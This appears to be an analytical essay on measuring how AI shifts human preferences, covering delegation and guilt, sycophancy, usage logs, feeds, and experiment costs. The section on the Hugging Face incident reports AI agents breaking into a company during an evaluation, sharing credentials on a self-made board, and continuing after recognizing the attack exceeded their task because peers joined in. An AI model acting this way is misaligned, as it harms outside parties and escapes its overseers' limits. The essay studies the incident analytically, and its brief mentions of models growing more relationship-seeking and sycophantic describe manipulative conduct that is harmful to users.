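A model with fixed preferences can explain this. Suppose a lie would earn someone 4, but guilt would lower her payoff by 5 if she ordered a machine to lie, so she stays honest. If the software also lets her set a vague goal such as "maximize earnings", which earns the same 4 but lowers her payoff by only 2 through guilt, she will choose it and gain 2. Her preferences are the same, but she has a new action. The modeler's mistake would be to leave that action out of the game. Testing whether people feel less guilt after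 months of delegating would take a longer experiment.

According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that flattering answers from an AI can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more trusting of the AI. This looks like a change in a relational preference, but a change in belief could also produce it. In Rabin's model of reciprocity, someone who comes to believe that a friend treated her badly will stop cooperating with him, even though she still wants to repay kindness with kindness.

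### What conversation logs and feeds leave out

Company records cover far more people than any experiment, over longer periods, but the results depend heavily on what researchers count. An analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, which Zhao and colleagues cite, found that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, 33% of UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of messages and the second is a share of people. A person who sends 1,000 messages a year, 19 of them personal, fits both.

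Neither figure measures how often people let an AI make value judgments for them. A user who asks whether to forgive her brother may want arguments to consider, or she may do whatever the assistant suggests. The conversation usually ends before she acts, so a researcher who reads only the log has to guess how much she relied on the answer.

Selection is another problem, because people choose how much to use AI. Suppose 30% of people are lonely, and 60% of lonely people become heavy users, compared with 30% of everyone else. About 46% of heavy users would then be lonely, compared with 20% of light users, even if AI had no effect on loneliness. Following the same people over time helps, but their lives also change for other reasons, and the records don't show what would have happened without AI.

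Recommender systems raise the same difficulty. An auditor can compare what a feed promotes with what its users say they want. Suppose a feed stays 40% political all year, while the share users say they want rises from 20% in January to 35% in December. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the feed. Users may have come to like political posts because they saw so many, or those who disliked them may have left. To separate these explanations, the company would have to give a randomly chosen group of users a different feed and keep surveying users who leave.

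Records of the AI systems themselves are easier to interpret. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and used another language model to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly each model sought a relationship with the user. Scores rose by about one point a year. By 2025, the typical model was a little over halfway between the default version of Llama and the version that participants found most engaging and became most attached to. Training on users' short-term approval could explain the trend, as Kirk and colleagues suggest, but developers may also have deliberately chosen a friendlier style.

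### The Hugging Face incident

The strongest field evidence against assuming fixed rules comes from AI agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt and colleagues, whose report on the attack Chassang quotes in *Interactive Alignment*, found that a message board the agents had improvised was critical to the attack, because the agents used it to share discoveries and credentials and to coordinate complicated operations.

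The board connected agents that were working on separate evaluations. Once they could communicate, they were in one large game, with information and joint actions that no single evaluation included. An equilibrium calculated for an isolated agent would have been little use in predicting what they did.

It is less clear that the agents' aims changed. According to the reports Chassang cites, the agent that started the board had misunderstood how its task would be scored. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task found the board, accepted the first agent's misunderstanding and began to organize hundreds of others. Another agent noted that the attack was outside its task, but decided to continue because the task seemed impossible and its peers were already taking part. At least one agent judged the attack unethical and refused.

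These cases differ in the same way as the human ones. An agent that accepts a false account of the scoring has changed a belief but may still aim to score well. The agent that continued because its peers were doing so looks more like a conditional cooperator, whose willingness to break a rule depends on how many others break it. Its preferences needn't have changed either, since it had only learned what the others were doing. The evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what caused their behavior.

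Chassang interprets the incident as cultural transmission. Whole constitutions spread from farm to farm in his farming simulation, but he argues that what spread at Hugging Face was ideas, much as bacteria can pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria. If so, shutting down the agent that started the board would not have been enough, because its ideas would have survived in messages and files. He therefore recommends that developers also track what a rogue agent has written and keep that text away from other agents.

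He acknowledges that the reports don't suggest the agents made full copies of themselves, so the incident doesn't match the mechanism in his model. His model also leaves out the spread of individual ideas, which would be harder to analyze. The messages show that ideas passed between agents, but not that some ideas spread further because they brought success, which an evolutionary explanation also requires. Agents with similar training and tasks might also have reached some of the same conclusions separately. Researchers could test this in a secure environment by giving some groups of agents a board with a false account of the scoring, others a board with a correct account, and others no board.

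### Short studies and slow changes

The theory of changing reward functions predicts when an AI would have an incentive to influence people. None of the experiments with people tests that prediction directly, because none trains an AI on people's reactions and checks whether it learns to change what they want. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to persuade, and Kirk and colleagues set the friendliness of theirs by hand. Their results show that an AI can influence people, so an AI with such an incentive could act on it.

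The experiments also cover much less time than the theory is concerned with.

| Study | Exposure | Main measure | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hackenburg and colleagues, policies** | One conversation | Opinions | 5 to 10 months later |
| **Hackenburg and colleagues, donations** | One conversation | Behavior | About 4.5 months later |
| **Glickman and Sharot, faces** | 300 judgments | Judgments | During the task |
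| **Kirk and colleagues** | Four weeks | Ratings and stated intentions | End of the four weeks |
| **Shi and colleagues, daily use** | 28 days | Stated preferences | End of the 28 days |
| **Zhao and colleagues** | Two weeks without AI | Loneliness and social contact | Two weeks later |

The longest follow-ups came after a single conversation, and the studies of repeated AI use ended when participants stopped using the AI. These studies can't show whether a preference formed over a month would fade like an opinion about a policy or keep growing with further use.

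Asking people what they prefer can also change their answers. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people's preferences depended on whether researchers asked them to choose, rate or price the options. In others, people valued an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A comparison group that answers the same questions removes much of this problem, but a before-and-after survey alone doesn't.

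A longer experiment would be expensive. Suppose a year of AI use changed people's answers by 2 points on a 100-point scale, about the size of the AI's remaining effect on policy opinions. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. They would need fewer if they also used each person's answers from the start of the year. At the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues paid, paying 2,450 people to avoid AI for a year would cost about $5 million.

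Even that experiment could miss a change in society as a whole. People who gave up AI would still have friends, employers and news sources that used it. If AI changed what all of them valued, both groups could change together, leaving almost no difference between them. To detect such a change, researchers would have to compare whole schools or towns that adopted AI at different times.
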